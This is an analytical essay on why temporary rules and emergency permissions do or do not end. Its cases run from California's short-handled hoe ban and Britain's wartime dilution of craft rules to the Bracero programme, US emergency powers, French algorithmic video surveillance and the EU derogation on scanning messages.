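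The campaign against the short-handled hoe began in a bar in Soledad in 1968, when farmworkers approached Maurice Jourdane, a lawyer with the legal aid organisation California Rural Legal Assistance (CRLA). Ferris and Sandoval write in *The Death of the Short-Handled Hoe* that the farmworkers challenged him to get rid of the tool. Jourdane tried it himself, and within a couple of hours he had sharp pain down his spine and a numb shoulder, according to Voices of Monterey Bay's *A fight for justice* (2025).

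In September 1972, farmworkers represented by California Rural Legal Assistance (CRLA) petitioned the state's Division of Industrial Safety to ban the short-handled hoe. Under an existing regulation, "Unsafe hand tools shall not be used," so they only had to persuade the agency that the hoe was unsafe and did not need a new law.

All eleven doctors who testified agreed that using the hoe for a long time would permanently damage the spine. The Supreme Court of California later summarised their evidence in *Carmona v. Division of Industrial Safety* (1975). Bending puts great stress on the spinal discs. As the discs wear out, the stress shifts to the bones and joints, which become arthritic. A note accompanying Dr Jerome Lackner's statement in *This instrument of Torture* mentions a study in which workers who used the hoe were more than four times as likely as others to suffer permanently disabling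 back injuries.

Growers had little medical evidence of their own. One from the Salinas Valley told the hearing that thinning lettuce "hurts badly for about three days" and then "you're in shape", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Short-Handled Hoe Ban*. They put more effort into arguing that they had no substitute for the short-handled hoe. The Cry Wolf Project's *The Short-Handled Hoe Hearings* (2011) quotes a lettuce grower who warned in 1973 that a ban would "absolutely do away with the industry", and another who said in 1975 that it would "bankrupt California's largest industry". The lawyers replied that most farming regions of the United States used long hoes for every crop. Their lead petitioner, Sebastian Carmona, had never seen a short one until he came from Texas in 1959.

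The agency rejected the petition in 1973 because it had found no defect in the hoe itself, only danger in how people used it. On 13 January 1975 the state supreme court unanimously overturned that decision. It held that a tool may be unsafe if it causes injury, even gradually, when people use it as intended. The court sent the question back to the agency, although many accounts say that it banned the hoe. State law defined safety as the freedom from danger that "the nature of the employment reasonably permits", so the agency still had to consider whether growers needed the tool.

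Jerry Brown had become governor that month. When the regulators did not act, Jourdane called the United Farm Workers, whose leader, Cesar Chavez, had used the hoe in his youth. The union contacted Brown, who put pressure on the agency, and it issued an order that treated any use of the hoe as a violation. CRLA (2025) gives 7 April 1975 as the date of the court's ruling, but this is more likely the date of the order, since the agency held further hearings in late March.

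The industry did not collapse. The figures below come from USDA's *California Head Lettuce, 1920-2006* (2007). A hundredweight is 100 pounds.

| Year | Acres harvested | Hundredweight per acre | Production, million hundredweight | Price per hundredweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 144,900 | 220 | 31.8 | $4.60 |
| 1974 | 150,700 | 240 | 36.4 | $6.80 |
| 1975 | 156,500 | 250 | 39.1 | $6.40 |
| 1976 | 155,100 | 255 | 39.6 | $8.27 |
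| 1978 | 159,400 | 280 | 44.3 | $9.09 |

Lettuce production rose by 22% in the four years after 1974, compared with 15% in the four years before. The price rose by about a third, roughly in line with American consumer prices. The prediction of ruin was wrong, but the ban could still have cost growers money, because lettuce profits swing too widely to tell. A University of California farm adviser quoted in a *Feb 26th 1979 report on the Imperial Valley lettuce strike* estimated that growers lost an average of $400 an acre in 1974, before the ban, broke even in 1975 and lost $180 an acre in 1976.

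The output figures are also an imperfect test of the long hoe because, for several years, many growers had workers weed and thin with short knives and machetes instead (John Ross, The Michigan Daily, 1985). A CRLA lawyer told Ross that these tools strained the back even more than the short hoe had. The Oakland Museum of California's *Object of the Week* credits the ban with a 34% fall in farmworkers' back injuries. Because knives were still in use, that figure would be more convincing if it were compared with the trend in states that had never used the short hoe.

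Other states had always managed without the tool, so the need for it was doubtful from the start, and the ban doesn't fit the simple pattern of a need that ended. What changed was who could challenge the growers' claim. Farmworkers were numerous, poor and scattered, so Olson would expect them to lose, and for decades they did. In the 1960s they gained a union and publicly funded lawyers, and then a governor who was willing to listen to the union. This shift in power was visible before the ban and had separate causes.

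Mokyr's account explains both sides, since growers wanted to keep a method they had built their work around and farmworkers wanted to protect their backs. In the labour market, a worker who disliked the hoe could only refuse the job, and Carmona needed the money. The petition moved the decision to an agency and a court. But the workers' wish to protect themselves doesn't explain why they won in 1975 rather than 1935.

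Yandle's account fits this case less well, at least at first. No firm stood to make much money from the ban on the short hoe, yet it has lasted for more than fifty years. In 1985 state officials proposed to let workers use the hoe for five minutes in each hour. Farmworkers objected, and so did the Western Growers Association, even though it had never accepted the medical evidence. The proposal defined the hoe by the angle of the worker's back instead of the length of the handle, and the association feared that this definition would lead to a review of the other short tools still in use. Ten years after losing their fight against the ban, the growers therefore had a commercial reason to defend it in its existing form.

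The use of knives eventually led to a stricter rule. In 2003 labour groups campaigned against weeding by hand, and the Los Angeles Times' *Advocates for Farm Laborers Seek a Ban on Hand Weeding* quotes a lawyer who called the practice a "loophole". The state responded in 2004 with what amounts to a small essential-use test. The rule, in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Hand-Held Tools*, bars employers from having people weed by hand while stooped unless there is no reasonable alternative, which employers must prove if an inspector asks. Organic crops, seedlings, very closely spaced plants and plants in small containers are exempt. Workers who do a lot of hand weeding get extra rest. Growers now plan around these limits, and Western Growers' *Best Practices* (2025) explains to members how to comply.

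### Protective and protectionist rules

The streetcar companies profited from the jitney ordinances, but a company's motive for making a safety argument has no bearing on whether the argument is true. Firms that lose business to a dangerous product are often the first to collect evidence against it, because nobody else has the money or the incentive. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, allows that resistance to a new technique can even benefit society by making it more stable. Many modern accounts of the jitneys come from writers who favour deregulation, so those accounts deserve some scepticism too.

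The content of a rule is better evidence of its purpose than the motives of its supporters. A rule meant to protect people should closely match the danger. In 1919, for example, Kansas City appointed a jitney inspector whose first job was to make sure the cars were safe. A rule that grants franchises only if the public "needs" another service does nothing about bad brakes. If a city could have inspected the cars but banned them instead, it was more likely trying to protect the streetcars than the public.

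Compulsory insurance is harder to judge. Suppose the average jitney caused $60 in injuries a year. Insurance at a little over $60 would make each driver pay for the harm he was likely to do. If the only available policy cost $300, the requirement would also drive out drivers whose service was worth more than the harm they caused. Even then, insurers could have had honest reasons for charging that much, because they had few accident records and many untrained drivers to cover.

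Another check is whether a rule covers everyone who creates the same danger. Oakland's draft applied to taxis and hire cars as well as jitneys, which counts in its favour. California's ban on the hoe did poorly on this check until 2004 because it left out knives that injured people in the same way. But that gap favoured the growers, so it suggests a compromise with the industry rather than a plot against a competitor.

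Some rules are meant to keep a public service running, rather than to improve safety or protect private profit. By 1957 jitneys in St. Louis, known there as service cars, carried about 70% of midday passengers on the routes where they competed with public transport. A consultant wanted to end them because the transit company needed the income from busy routes to pay for quiet ones. People in outlying districts would lose a service if that income disappeared, so the argument is serious. Saltzman and Solomon think the argument is typical of an industry that would rather eliminate its competitors than improve. A city could test it by comparing the cost of a direct subsidy for the quiet routes with what passengers would lose without the jitneys.

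The best evidence would be the change in injuries. For jitneys, this means comparing injuries per passenger journey before and after the ordinances, and against cities such as Jersey City, where jitneys kept running. The count should include people who walked or drove themselves once the jitneys had gone, because even a ban with sincere supporters does not protect passengers if it moves them into more dangerous forms of travel.

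## What happens to workplace rules suspended in an emergency?

Opponents of the jitney and the short-handled hoe began campaigning when people were already using the technology, but skilled engineering workers in Britain set their terms beforehand. In March 1915 their unions agreed to suspend their rules about who could run which machine, on condition that the rules would return after the war, and in 1919 Parliament turned that promise into law. Few permissions granted out of necessity have had both an agreed end and a written record of how employers used them, so this case is a good test of how reliable a promise to end one is.

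### The Treasury Agreement

Before the war, the engineering unions limited the number of apprentices, kept certain machines for skilled men, and shut out women and any man who had not served an apprenticeship. These rules rested on custom and local agreement, not on law. Macassey, who had been in charge of shipyard labour at the Admiralty, wrote in *Labour Policy—False and True* (1922) that they gave the craftsman a monopoly of his trade and as much security against unemployment as he could get.

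The war soon created a severe shortage of skilled engineers. The government tried releasing them from the army and bringing in Belgian refugees and Canadian mechanics, but this was nowhere near enough. The remaining option was *dilution*. Employers would give the easier parts of skilled work to women and less skilled men, often with new machines, and move the craftsmen to the hardest jobs or put them in charge of the newcomers.

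Employers proposed relaxing union practices in late 1914 but failed because workers suspected them of wanting to cut wages. The unions then told the government to deal with the matter itself. On 17 March 1915 ministers met the leaders of most of the large unions at the Treasury. The unions agreed to relax their practices on war work if the government made its contractors promise that any departure "shall only be for the period of the War". The largest engineering union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, did not agree until 25 March, when ministers added that they intended to limit the profits of the firms concerned.

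Ministers had hoped that the Treasury Agreement would also stop strikes, but it didn't. By Macassey's figures, 44 new disputes began in April and 63 in May. Prices were rising and firms were making large profits, while workers had promised not to use their bargaining power. In July 1915 the Munitions of War Act gave the agreement legal force, limited profits at the main munitions firms and required employers to record every departure from the old rules.

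Workers did not accept dilution as a general improvement to factories. In May 1917 about 200,000 engineers went on strike, partly over the extension of dilution to private work. Wrigley (2023), in *The Lloyd George Coalition Governments*, considers these the strikes that most threatened the government's ability to fight the war.

By 1919 the minister of labour, Robert Horne, had found records of between 30,000 and 40,000 departures from workplace rules, and he thought the list was incomplete. According to Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, he said three quarters were changes such as women working on machines that only men had run before, boys doing men's work, or piece rates replacing hourly rates.

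### The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act

One MP asked Horne why the government needed a law to restore rules that had never depended on law. Horne replied that the government had given a pledge and had no other way to make employers honour it. J. R. Clynes, a Labour MP who had attended the Treasury conference as a union delegate, said the unions could not trust the employers to restore the rules themselves.

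Committees of employers and unions negotiated the terms of Britain's Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act, which received royal assent on 15 August 1919 (Hansard, 1919). Employers had two months to restore any practice they had departed from because of the war, and then had to maintain it for a year. Firms founded during the war had to adopt the pre-war practices of comparable older firms (Hansard, 1919). An employer who failed to comply faced a fine of £25 a day. The munitions tribunals, the local courts that had enforced wartime labour law, stayed open to hear the cases, but a complainant had to give the employer a week's notice first.

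The unions could also waive their rights. The Act, as given in Wolfe (1923), *Labour Supply and Regulation*, allowed an employer a defence if the union that had maintained a practice before the war had agreed to modify it. If a firm new to the trade honestly misunderstood which practice applied, the tribunal could explain the obligation instead of fining the firm.

Several of the Bill's supporters hoped the unions would make little use of it. Horne pointed out that Britain had run up foreign debts of £1,500 million during the war and could not afford to produce less. Seddon, an MP who had taken part in the 1915 agreement on the union side, supported the Bill because the government had to keep its word, but he thought fully restoring the old practices would be disastrous. He hoped the Act would soon be a "dead letter".

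### How far the old rules returned

Formally, the permission lapsed and the old rules came back. Marion Kozak's doctoral thesis, *Women Munition Workers During the First World War*, describes a fairly smooth process with very few prosecutions. Many employers had restored the rules before the Act passed.

Kozak follows the historian G. D. H. Cole, who thought that employers wanted to return to peacetime production without more disputes. Wartime methods had also been designed to turn out huge numbers of identical shells, and did not suit the orders that came in right after the war. If Cole is right, many firms would have given up much of their dilution (the use of less skilled workers for skilled work) in 1919 even without a law requiring it.

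The small number of prosecutions is hard to interpret, because it could also mean that unions were trading their rights away. The legal historian Gerry Rubin argues in *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989) that the Act served mainly to strengthen the unions in negotiations. The waiver made this possible. Suppose a firm saved £40 a week by keeping less skilled workers on some machines. If the union complained and won, the firm would have to give up the saving or pay £150 in fines for a six-day week. It would do better to offer its skilled men a raise of, say, £20 a week in return for the union's consent. The union would then have gained from a rule it never enforced, and the case would never have reached a tribunal.

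Some trade unionists had thought about the rules this way during the war. Rubin quotes a 1917 speaker who loathed the pre-war conditions and wanted to "barter them for better conditions".

Unions that did go to the tribunals had mixed results. Rubin cites a count of 25 complaints on the Clyde, the centre of shipbuilding and engineering around Glasgow. In one, a woodworkers' union accused a packing-box maker of keeping women in jobs that had belonged to men. The employer won in February 1921. In Yorkshire, the engineers' union took a firm through an appeal and back to the local tribunal, which fined it £50, equivalent to the penalty for two days of disobedience.

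A Scottish appeal judgment went so badly for the unions that David Shackleton, the senior official at the Ministry of Labour, privately agreed they had reason to complain. He wrote that the judgment was "not in harmony with the promises". A union official told the tribunal that the workers could not follow the legal subtleties and simply thought the government was breaking its pledge.

The Act required firms to maintain the old practices only until about October 1920, or August for those that had restored them before it passed. Kozak dates the end of the post-war boom to the summer of 1920. The Act therefore protected skilled men while they were in demand and could have defended many of their rules by threatening to strike. Its protection ended as the slump began and that threat lost its force.

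Wrigley describes how the severe recession of 1921–22 shifted power to the employers. In 1922 they locked out the engineers in a dispute over managers' authority and heavily defeated them. Rubin traces the background of the lockout partly to the earlier conflict over restoration. Ellis Smith, a craft union member who later became an MP, told Parliament in 1942, "We got few benefits from that Act." He remembered being locked out for weeks, while others were out for months, and then losing £1 a week in wages.

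The old rules did return, but the law required them for only a year. Smith was on the losing side of the lockout, and his judgement may undervalue what unions obtained by waiving their rights, since nobody seems to have added up what they gained. Even so, the record seems to show little lasting protection.

### Women and the other absent parties

Clynes supported the Bill but warned that it affected people besides the employers and unions that had agreed on it, including the hundreds of thousands of men and women who did not belong to those unions. He said many women now had to support families because of the war and needed decent wages as a right and not as a favour. He added that less skilled men also deserved a chance to rise, which the skilled men's rules denied them.

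The public was the other absent party. Clynes argued that if workers limited output, goods would become scarce and expensive, and wages would buy less. He understood why workers had limited output, since employers had often cut pay rates when they worked faster. He proposed guaranteeing workers a share of the gains from higher output so that they would no longer need the old limits.

His point about the less skilled workers needs qualification. Jack Jones, an MP who spoke for general workers, had sat on the committee that negotiated the Bill. He accepted it because he trusted the skilled unions to settle any difficulties. He accused some of the MPs who spoke up for women and ex-soldiers of using them to weaken trade unionism, and he feared that employers would use women to push down men's wages. The unskilled men were therefore represented in the negotiations, but the women had good reason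 to doubt that Jones spoke for them.

MPs tried to protect the women by amending the Bill. One proposal would have stopped the Bill from barring a woman, because of her sex, from work she could do. The Speaker doubted that the proposal was in order, since it would have contradicted the Bill. Excluding women was indeed one of the practices that Parliament was restoring. Women did get an assurance that the Bill would not apply to industries new since the war.

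Edward Wood, a Conservative MP, put the number of women in the affected trades in July 1918 at 792,000, of whom only 450,000 were directly replacing men. He worried that the Bill would shut out the other 340,000 or so as well. Horne said the Bill restored only what had existed before and kept no woman out of a job that had been open to her then. In a written answer in Hansard (1919), he confirmed that employers would have to dismiss "diluted labour", male or female, wherever employing it broke the old practice and no agreement allowed it. He could not say how many women this would affect, partly because so many had already left.

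Many women lost their munitions jobs before the Act passed, so those losses can't be attributed to it. The Georgetown filling factory near Glasgow, which put explosives into shells, discharged 15,000 women around the end of November 1918. Woolwich Arsenal in London employed 24,360 women before the Armistice and about 9,000 by February 1919, six months before the Act passed. Most of these women lost their jobs because the army had stopped ordering shells, and would have lost them even without any pledge to the unions.

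The pledge did more damage to the women's chances of finding similar work. The government had trained women for engineering during the war, but ended those courses in October 1918. Stephenson Kent, the official in charge of demobilising civilian workers, wrote that because of the deadlock over the war pledges the women "must all sooner or later be dismissed" and find work in what had been women's trades before the war. In April 1919 the Ministry of Labour restricted its training to those trades, including domestic service.

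Officials in several regions reported that many women preferred factory work to domestic service, but in the first half of 1920 domestic service made up about two thirds of the vacancies that labour exchanges filled for women. Kozak points out that skilled men had agreed to dilution in return for a guarantee, while the women who made it possible had no promise of a job, other work or compensation.

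The metal and chemical industries still employed more women in July 1920 than in July 1914. Kozak attributes this to a prewar trend of hiring women for simple, repetitive work. The increase had little to do with the semi-skilled jobs that many women had learned during the war.

### Why the government kept its promise

Many powerful people would have preferred to keep dilution. A government committee on the engineering industry wanted women to continue doing the lighter repetitive jobs. The socialist writer Sidney Webb also thought wartime methods had benefits for the nation, and in 1917 he doubted whether the government could make employers scrap their new machines and dismiss tens of thousands of people.

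Fear of the unions probably mattered most. In April 1918 officials at the Ministry of Munitions told the prime minister, David Lloyd George, that breaking the pledges would be unwise even if it were honourable, and they mentioned the danger of a general strike. The engineers had shown a year earlier that they could stop work on a huge scale. The wave of strikes that followed the Armistice was still going on when Parliament debated the Bill.

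The written record made it harder for the government to keep the promise in name only. A union that wanted a machine back for its members could often point to the employer's own note of when and how the practice had changed. Without the note, the employer could have claimed that the practice had never existed or had ended before the war. The union could also bring the case itself. Lettuce workers had to wait for an agency to decide that a tool was unsafe, but the British unions only had to show that a practice had changed because of the war.

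However, the same bargain left out anyone who could not threaten to strike. In 1918 women munitions workers marched in Woolwich to ask for gradual dismissals and unemployment benefit of £1 a week. The government agreed to pay a temporary benefit, partly because it feared unrest, but the women got no legal claim to their jobs.

### The 1942 Act

Britain made almost the same bargain in the Second World War, but this time the old rules did not come back. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour and a former union leader, introduced a second restoration bill in February 1942. In Hansard's *Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices* (1942), he described the unions' practices as something close to a property right, since workers had spent years winning them.

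Bevin tried to improve on the 1919 Act. Employers would have to maintain the restored practices for 18 months instead of a year, because re-equipping a large factory for peacetime work could take up to a year. Disputes would go to conciliation and then arbitration, and an employer would face court only after ignoring the arbitrators' decision. As before, the union that had maintained a practice could agree to waive it. Bevin acknowledged that restoration would hurt workers who had entered these jobs during the war, but said they owed the opportunity to other people's sacrifices.

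The duty to restore the rules would begin two months after the end of the war, and the Act let the minister decide when the war had ended for this purpose. No minister had done so by 1950. Each year the government postponed the date with the agreement of unions and employers. Hansard's *Trade Practices* records that one postponement was made to avoid disturbing production.

In November 1950 the minister of labour, George Isaacs, told MPs that women were still doing what had been men's work in engineering and passenger transport. Less skilled workers were also still in craftsmen's jobs, and the unions had admitted them. Hansard (1950) reports his impression that neither side wanted to go back. He introduced a bill that removed the deadline for choosing a date to restore the old practices, and it received royal assent that December, according to Hansard. A Conservative MP who supported the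 bill said it put the practices into "cold storage", and hoped they would stay there until they could be forgotten.

The unions could have insisted on their rights but chose not to, plausibly because there was hardly any unemployment in 1950. The same MP explained that workers had created the restrictive practices out of fear of unemployment. The shortage of workers that had justified dilution had never really ended, so the craftsmen had less to fear from dilution. They still refused to give up the legal right to restoration, in case unemployment returned.

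### The Bracero programme

In the same year as Bevin's bill, the United States granted a wartime permission that put its own farmworkers at risk. Growers said the army and munitions factories had taken their labour, and in August 1942 the American and Mexican governments agreed to let Mexican workers, known as braceros, work on American farms under temporary contracts. The permission covered people, not a technology, but ending it greatly affected which technology growers used.

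The Bracero programme outlasted the Second World War by almost twenty years. Congress gave it a new legal basis in 1951, during the Korean War, and then kept renewing it. At its peak in 1956 it admitted about 445,000 workers in a year. The law required that braceros not harm the wages and conditions of domestic farmworkers, but most of those workers still had no union to enforce this rule. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration set higher minimum wages for braceros, and Congress let the programme end on 31 December 1964. Opponents of the programme argued that ending it would raise the pay of American farmworkers.

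The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel tested that prediction in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018). They collected government figures on farm wages and employment by state, and grouped the states by the share of their seasonal farm labour that had come from braceros in 1955. The share was more than a fifth in some states, smaller in others and zero in many. If excluding the braceros raised wages, pay should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that had relied on them most.

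The end of the bracero program did not raise farm wages, which followed similar paths in all three groups of states. The study also found no sign that growers replaced the braceros by hiring many more Americans. Clemens and colleagues conclude that growers instead changed their methods, buying machines where they were available. Machines harvested about 4% of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95% in 1968. Growers in the exposed states cut production of crops that still had to be harvested by hand, such as asparagus and strawberries.

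A machine can hold wages down even when workers become scarce. Suppose picking a ton of tomatoes by hand costs $10 in wages, and a machine can do it for $11. Once the braceros leave, growers compete for the remaining pickers and bid up their pay. But they will not pay more than $11 a ton, because above that the machine is cheaper. Wages can therefore rise by at most a tenth, however many workers have left.

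Later work supports the claim about technology. Shmuel San, in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023), matched patents to crops and found that inventors turned towards the crops that had depended most on braceros. The effect on wages is more disputed. The agricultural economist Philip Martin links the end of the programme to a 40% raise that Cesar Chavez's union won for grape workers in 1966. Both findings could be correct, because a large gain for a few thousand people in one crop may not show up in a state average. Without braceros, growers also had one less source of workers to replace strikers, which may have helped Chavez build the union that later pressed for a ban on the short-handled hoe.

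The study has two further weaknesses as a test of the effects of exclusion. The number of braceros had fallen by more than half before 1964, so growers had years to prepare and some of the effect may have come early. Undocumented workers also took some of the vacant jobs. In 1964 American officials caught about 87,000 people who were in the country illegally, and in 1970 they caught about 345,000. But most of that increase came in the later years, so it does not easily explain why wages did not jump in 1965 and 1966.

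British craftsmen were in a stronger position than American farmworkers because their rules covered the machine as well as the worker. A Clyde engineering firm that was short of skilled men could not get around the shortage by buying a simpler machine if the union insisted that only a skilled man could run it. The firm had to hire a skilled man or offer the union something in return for its consent. The farmworkers' supporters persuaded Congress to remove a group of competing workers, but growers could still choose their machines. Unions that write limits on automation into their contracts today want the same kind of control the craftsmen had.

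## Why do some temporary permissions outlive the need?

Britain ended wartime dilution roughly on schedule, but the Bracero program continued long after the war that had justified it. Temporary permissions outlast their need often enough that economists and lawyers argue about a general theory of why this happens.

### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs set out the theory of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. In his account, government grows slowly before a crisis, takes on new powers quickly during it, and gives up some of them afterwards, settling at a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis. Suppose a government's powers measure 100 before a war and would have reached 105 in peacetime. If they rise to 160 during the war and fall back to 120, the ratchet effect is the difference between 120 and 105, or 15.

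Higgs focused more on the government's authority than on its budget. Officials and firms that gain from a new power defend it, and the public gets used to it. Courts that approve an emergency measure set a precedent. Old emergency laws can also be used for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks.

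The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticised the theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) because they saw no convincing reason why powers should move in only one direction. People who can get used to surveillance during a war can get used to privacy again afterwards. Americans who oppose a war today have much stronger legal protection than those who opposed the First World War in 1917.

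The ratchet effect is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how large a government would have become without its crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in Europe. A single permission is easier to compare with what came before, because the old rule is on record. The right to copy semaglutide ended within months of the shortage's end, so the ratchet effect is at most a tendency.

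### Who renews a temporary power

American national emergencies are the best-known evidence for the ratchet effect. A president who declares one can use powers in 136 provisions of law, even for purposes unrelated to the emergency. Each declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by notifying Congress.

Zhong, Makridis and Diddams (2020), in *Emergency Executive Powers*, counted 64 declarations of national emergency since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, of which 35 were still in force in April 2020. By 2024 more than 40 were in force. The oldest was declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in 1981. Presidents have also used some declarations for unrelated purposes. In 2017 President Trump used the one made after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to let the Air Force, which was short of pilots, recall retired ones.

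Most of these declarations are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and a president may have good current reasons for sanctioning Iran. Zhong and his co-authors accept that, but they object that Congress should have passed an ordinary sanctions law at some point in forty years. The count therefore shows that emergency declarations last, but not that presidents kept 40 powers they no longer needed.

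The president both uses emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, which probably explains much of why so many emergencies remain in effect. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional without the president's signature, so Congress now needs two thirds of each house to overcome a veto. Congress did vote to end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

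Under a sunset clause that requires a vote, lawmakers can extend a temporary permission past its expiry date. In Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the COVID-19 emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies. More than 90% of them had included an expiry date, usually between 15 days and three months away, and virtually all had extended their orders at least once.

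Swiney was writing in June 2020, when the danger was real almost everywhere, so those renewals are not evidence that permissions outlive the need. Two of the states of emergency she cites ended promptly. New Zealand renewed its own every seven days and let it expire on 13 May 2020, after almost stopping the virus's spread. Spain ended its first on 21 June, though it declared another that October.

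Longer-lived temporary laws have a worse record of expiring on schedule. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act gave investigators new powers to tap phones and collect records, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms. Canada's parliament voted in 2007 to let two anti-terrorism powers expire, then brought them back in 2013.

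Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale, passing laws that put expiry dates on many of their agencies. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990 and found that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws. Reviewing agencies before they expired took up a lot of legislators' time and rarely led them to close an important one.

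### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

In May 2023 the French parliament authorised a trial of software that analyses live images from public cameras. The software sends an alert when it detects one of eight kinds of event, such as a fire, an abandoned bag or a person in a forbidden area. Police, fire services and the security staff of two public transport companies could use it. The law forbade facial recognition and required a person to decide what to do about each alert. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each deployment for up to a month at a time.

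The French government justified its trial of algorithmic video surveillance by citing the 2024 Paris Olympics. But the trial covered other large sporting and cultural events from the start and was due to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics closed. According to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), transport companies and local authorities were already using such software without being sure it was legal, and the trial gave them a legal basis.

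Opposition deputies challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court. The court upheld the trial on the condition that prefects end a deployment as soon as the circumstances that justified it have passed.

An independent committee then evaluated the trial. Four organisations had used the software 47 times, at about 30 events, with around 800 cameras. The software's accuracy depended heavily on what it was meant to detect.

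| Type of event | Result |
|---|---|
| Intrusion, movement in the wrong direction, overcrowding | Generally satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, because there were very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects, weapons | Uneven; only Cannes tested the detection of weapons |
| Fires, people who had fallen | Very unsatisfactory |

The alerts led to eight interventions, seven by the national railway company and one by the Paris police. The senators who reviewed the trial argued that this number understates the software's value, since an alert can help an operator even if nobody has to be sent. They also said the Olympics were a poor test, because there were already enough police on the streets to see most problems themselves. The evaluators called the operational benefit "limited but real" and concluded that the trial had not harmed civil liberties. They criticised the training of operators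 and said the public was told too little.

In February 2025 the Senate's law committee decided that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial under changed conditions. That was a reasonable response to a short trial, since most deployments outside the 29 days of the Games had lasted only two or three days. But a trial with an expiry date is supposed to end if nobody can show that it worked. The senators wanted success demonstrated before the system became permanent, yet they treated the lack of a clear result as a reason to extend the trial.

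More time may not produce a clear result either, because the law's stated purpose is to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, and attacks are very rare. Suppose one large event in 500 suffers an attack that the software could detect in time. The expected number of such attacks is 0.06 in a trial of 30 events and 0.6 in a trial of 300. A trial can measure how often the software mistakes a bench for a suitcase, but it will provide almost no evidence about whether the software helps prevent terrorism.

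Before the trial expired, Parliament tried to extend it by adding a clause to a transport security bill. The constitutional court struck out the clause on 24 April 2025 because it had no direct or indirect link to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounted in a later case. By then the trial had ended, and the software had no legal basis for almost a year.

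The next attempt was a bill to organise the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on draft laws, suggested adding to the title that the bill also made some measures from 2024 permanent. It also found that the government had not properly accounted for how those measures had worked. The bill became law on 20 March 2026 and revived the trial until 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games begin. One deputy had told an Assemblée nationale committee that the previous trial had run short of time. That is a fair argument for starting early, but it doesn't explain why the trial should end before the Games it was meant to prepare for.

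Within three months, parliament was considering another extension, in a public order bill known as RIPOST. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement n°CL513*, persuaded a National Assembly committee to delete the extension. The two left-wing deputies said that software looking for forgotten luggage had flagged street furniture and homeless people. In July the government put the extension back, arguing in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026) that a wider trial would test the technology in more varied settings and provide more lessons for the final evaluation.

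The joint committee text that the Assemblée nationale (2026) considered on 21 July extends the trial to 31 December 2030. It also widens the trial to cover events of any kind, such as political summits, and any public building or place that the interior minister lists, if it is particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. On 14 August the constitutional court upheld most of the law but struck out several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension remains in the law as Article 50.

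La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) objects that a prefect can now approve the software for three months at a time and renew the approval indefinitely. Under the joint committee's text, the three-month limit applies only where the danger comes from exceptional circumstances. Where the danger is permanent, approval can last as long as the permit for the cameras, which French law normally grants for up to five years. The prefect must still suspend the approval if its conditions no longer hold, but that seems unlikely when the danger is permanent.

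### Scanning private messages in the EU

For years, companies such as Facebook and Microsoft have voluntarily scanned messages for images of child sexual abuse. The most established method reduces each image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Other software is designed to detect new abuse images or adults grooming a child, but it makes more mistakes.

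This scanning became legally doubtful in the EU on 21 December 2020, when a change of definition brought online messaging services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. EU legislators meant to pass a permanent law on child abuse online. To cover the interval, they adopted a derogation in July 2021 that let the companies scan messages under certain conditions. The need was therefore partly legal, and it would end when the permanent law arrived.

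Legislators have still not adopted the permanent law. The European Commission proposed one in May 2022. The European Parliament was ready to negotiate in November 2023, but the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, did not agree on a position until November 2025. Meanwhile, in April 2024, legislators moved the derogation's expiry date from August of that year to 3 April 2026.

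In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the derogation by two years. Parliament would extend it only until August 2027, and for a narrower range of scanning. Two rounds of talks with the Council failed. On 26 March 2026, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The derogation expired a week later.

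An earlier gap in the permission began in December 2020, when the directive first applied to messaging. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and several smaller companies said they would continue. Over the following 18 weeks, the American centre that receives the companies' reports recorded a 58% fall in reports relating to the EU. Fewer reports do not necessarily mean that fewer children were rescued, because many reports are duplicates or produce no results. But the fall gave supporters of scanning a strong argument against ever allowing another gap.

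Opponents object that the companies search the messages of millions of people whom nobody suspects of a crime. To weigh that intrusion against the benefit, legislators would need to know how many reports lead to a conviction or a rescue, and how many are false alarms. The Commission reviewed the derogation in December 2023 and found the data too incomplete to conclude definitively whether it was proportionate. Companies and national authorities had counted different things in different ways.

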